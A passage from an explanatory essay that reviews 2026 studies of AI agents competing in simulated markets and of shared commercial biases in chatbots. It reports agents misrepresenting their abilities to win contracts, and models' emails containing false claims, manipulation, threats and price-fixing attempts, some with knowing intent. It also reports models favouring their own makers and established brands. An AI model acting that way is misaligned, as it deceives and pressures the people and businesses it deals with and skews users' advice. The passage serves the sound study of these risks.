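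Later work found deception in other competitive settings. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which AI agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) argues that operators of such marketplaces should change the incentives instead of relying on better models.

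*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied how models compete without training them to win. Thirteen models ran rival vending machine businesses for a simulated year and emailed one another. Of 2,583 emails, 12.6 percent contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices, and false claims made up about two thirds of these. The rates varied much more between individual models, from 3.5 to 38 percent, than between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which averaged 15, 11 and 12 percent.

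Many of the false claims may have been careless rather than strategic. Li and colleagues had summaries of the model's reasoning for 131 emails with false claims, and the main grader found no explicit intent to deceive in any of them. The models could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records. However, the reasoning behind 69 emails that had looked innocent showed knowing misrepresentation. Bad emails also became less common as the year went on, which doesn't fit a simple race to the bottom. The researchers had no comparable emails from businesses that weren't competing, so they can't say how much of the dishonesty came from competition.

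### Which biases are opposed and which are shared

Developers' interests conflict most clearly over their own products. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. A user who asks two such models which company is better may get conflicting answers and know to look further. But word associations are a weak guide to what models will advise. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimate whether or not the question included a tag naming OpenAI.

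Collina and colleagues cite concerns that developers train models to promote their creators' politics. Such biases would also partly cancel if the creators disagreed. If most of them leaned the same way, a second model's agreement would make the slant look like common sense.

Competing models may also share other commercial biases. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models strongly favored established brands when products were otherwise identical. A shopper who asked a second chatbot would probably be recommended another established brand. The harm to the shopper is limited, because the preference disappeared whenever the products differed in quality. But a new company with an equally good product could struggle to get a recommendation from any of these models.

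Developers also share an interest in users trusting chatbots and using them for more tasks. Whether this affects their models' answers is unclear. Researchers could test this by asking several companies' models when a person should see a doctor or lawyer instead of relying on a chatbot, and comparing the answers with independent experts' advice.

Companies may not even share an interest in long conversations. A company that sells advertising gains from each extra message, while one that charges a flat subscription pays for the extra computing. How a company makes money may therefore be a better guide to its bias than its name. If all chatbots share a bias, the user needs an adviser with the opposite interest. A lawyer who wants clients has a reason to point out what a chatbot can't do, so someone with a legal problem may learn more from one chatbot and one lawyer than from three chatbots,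 even though the lawyer isn't neutral either.
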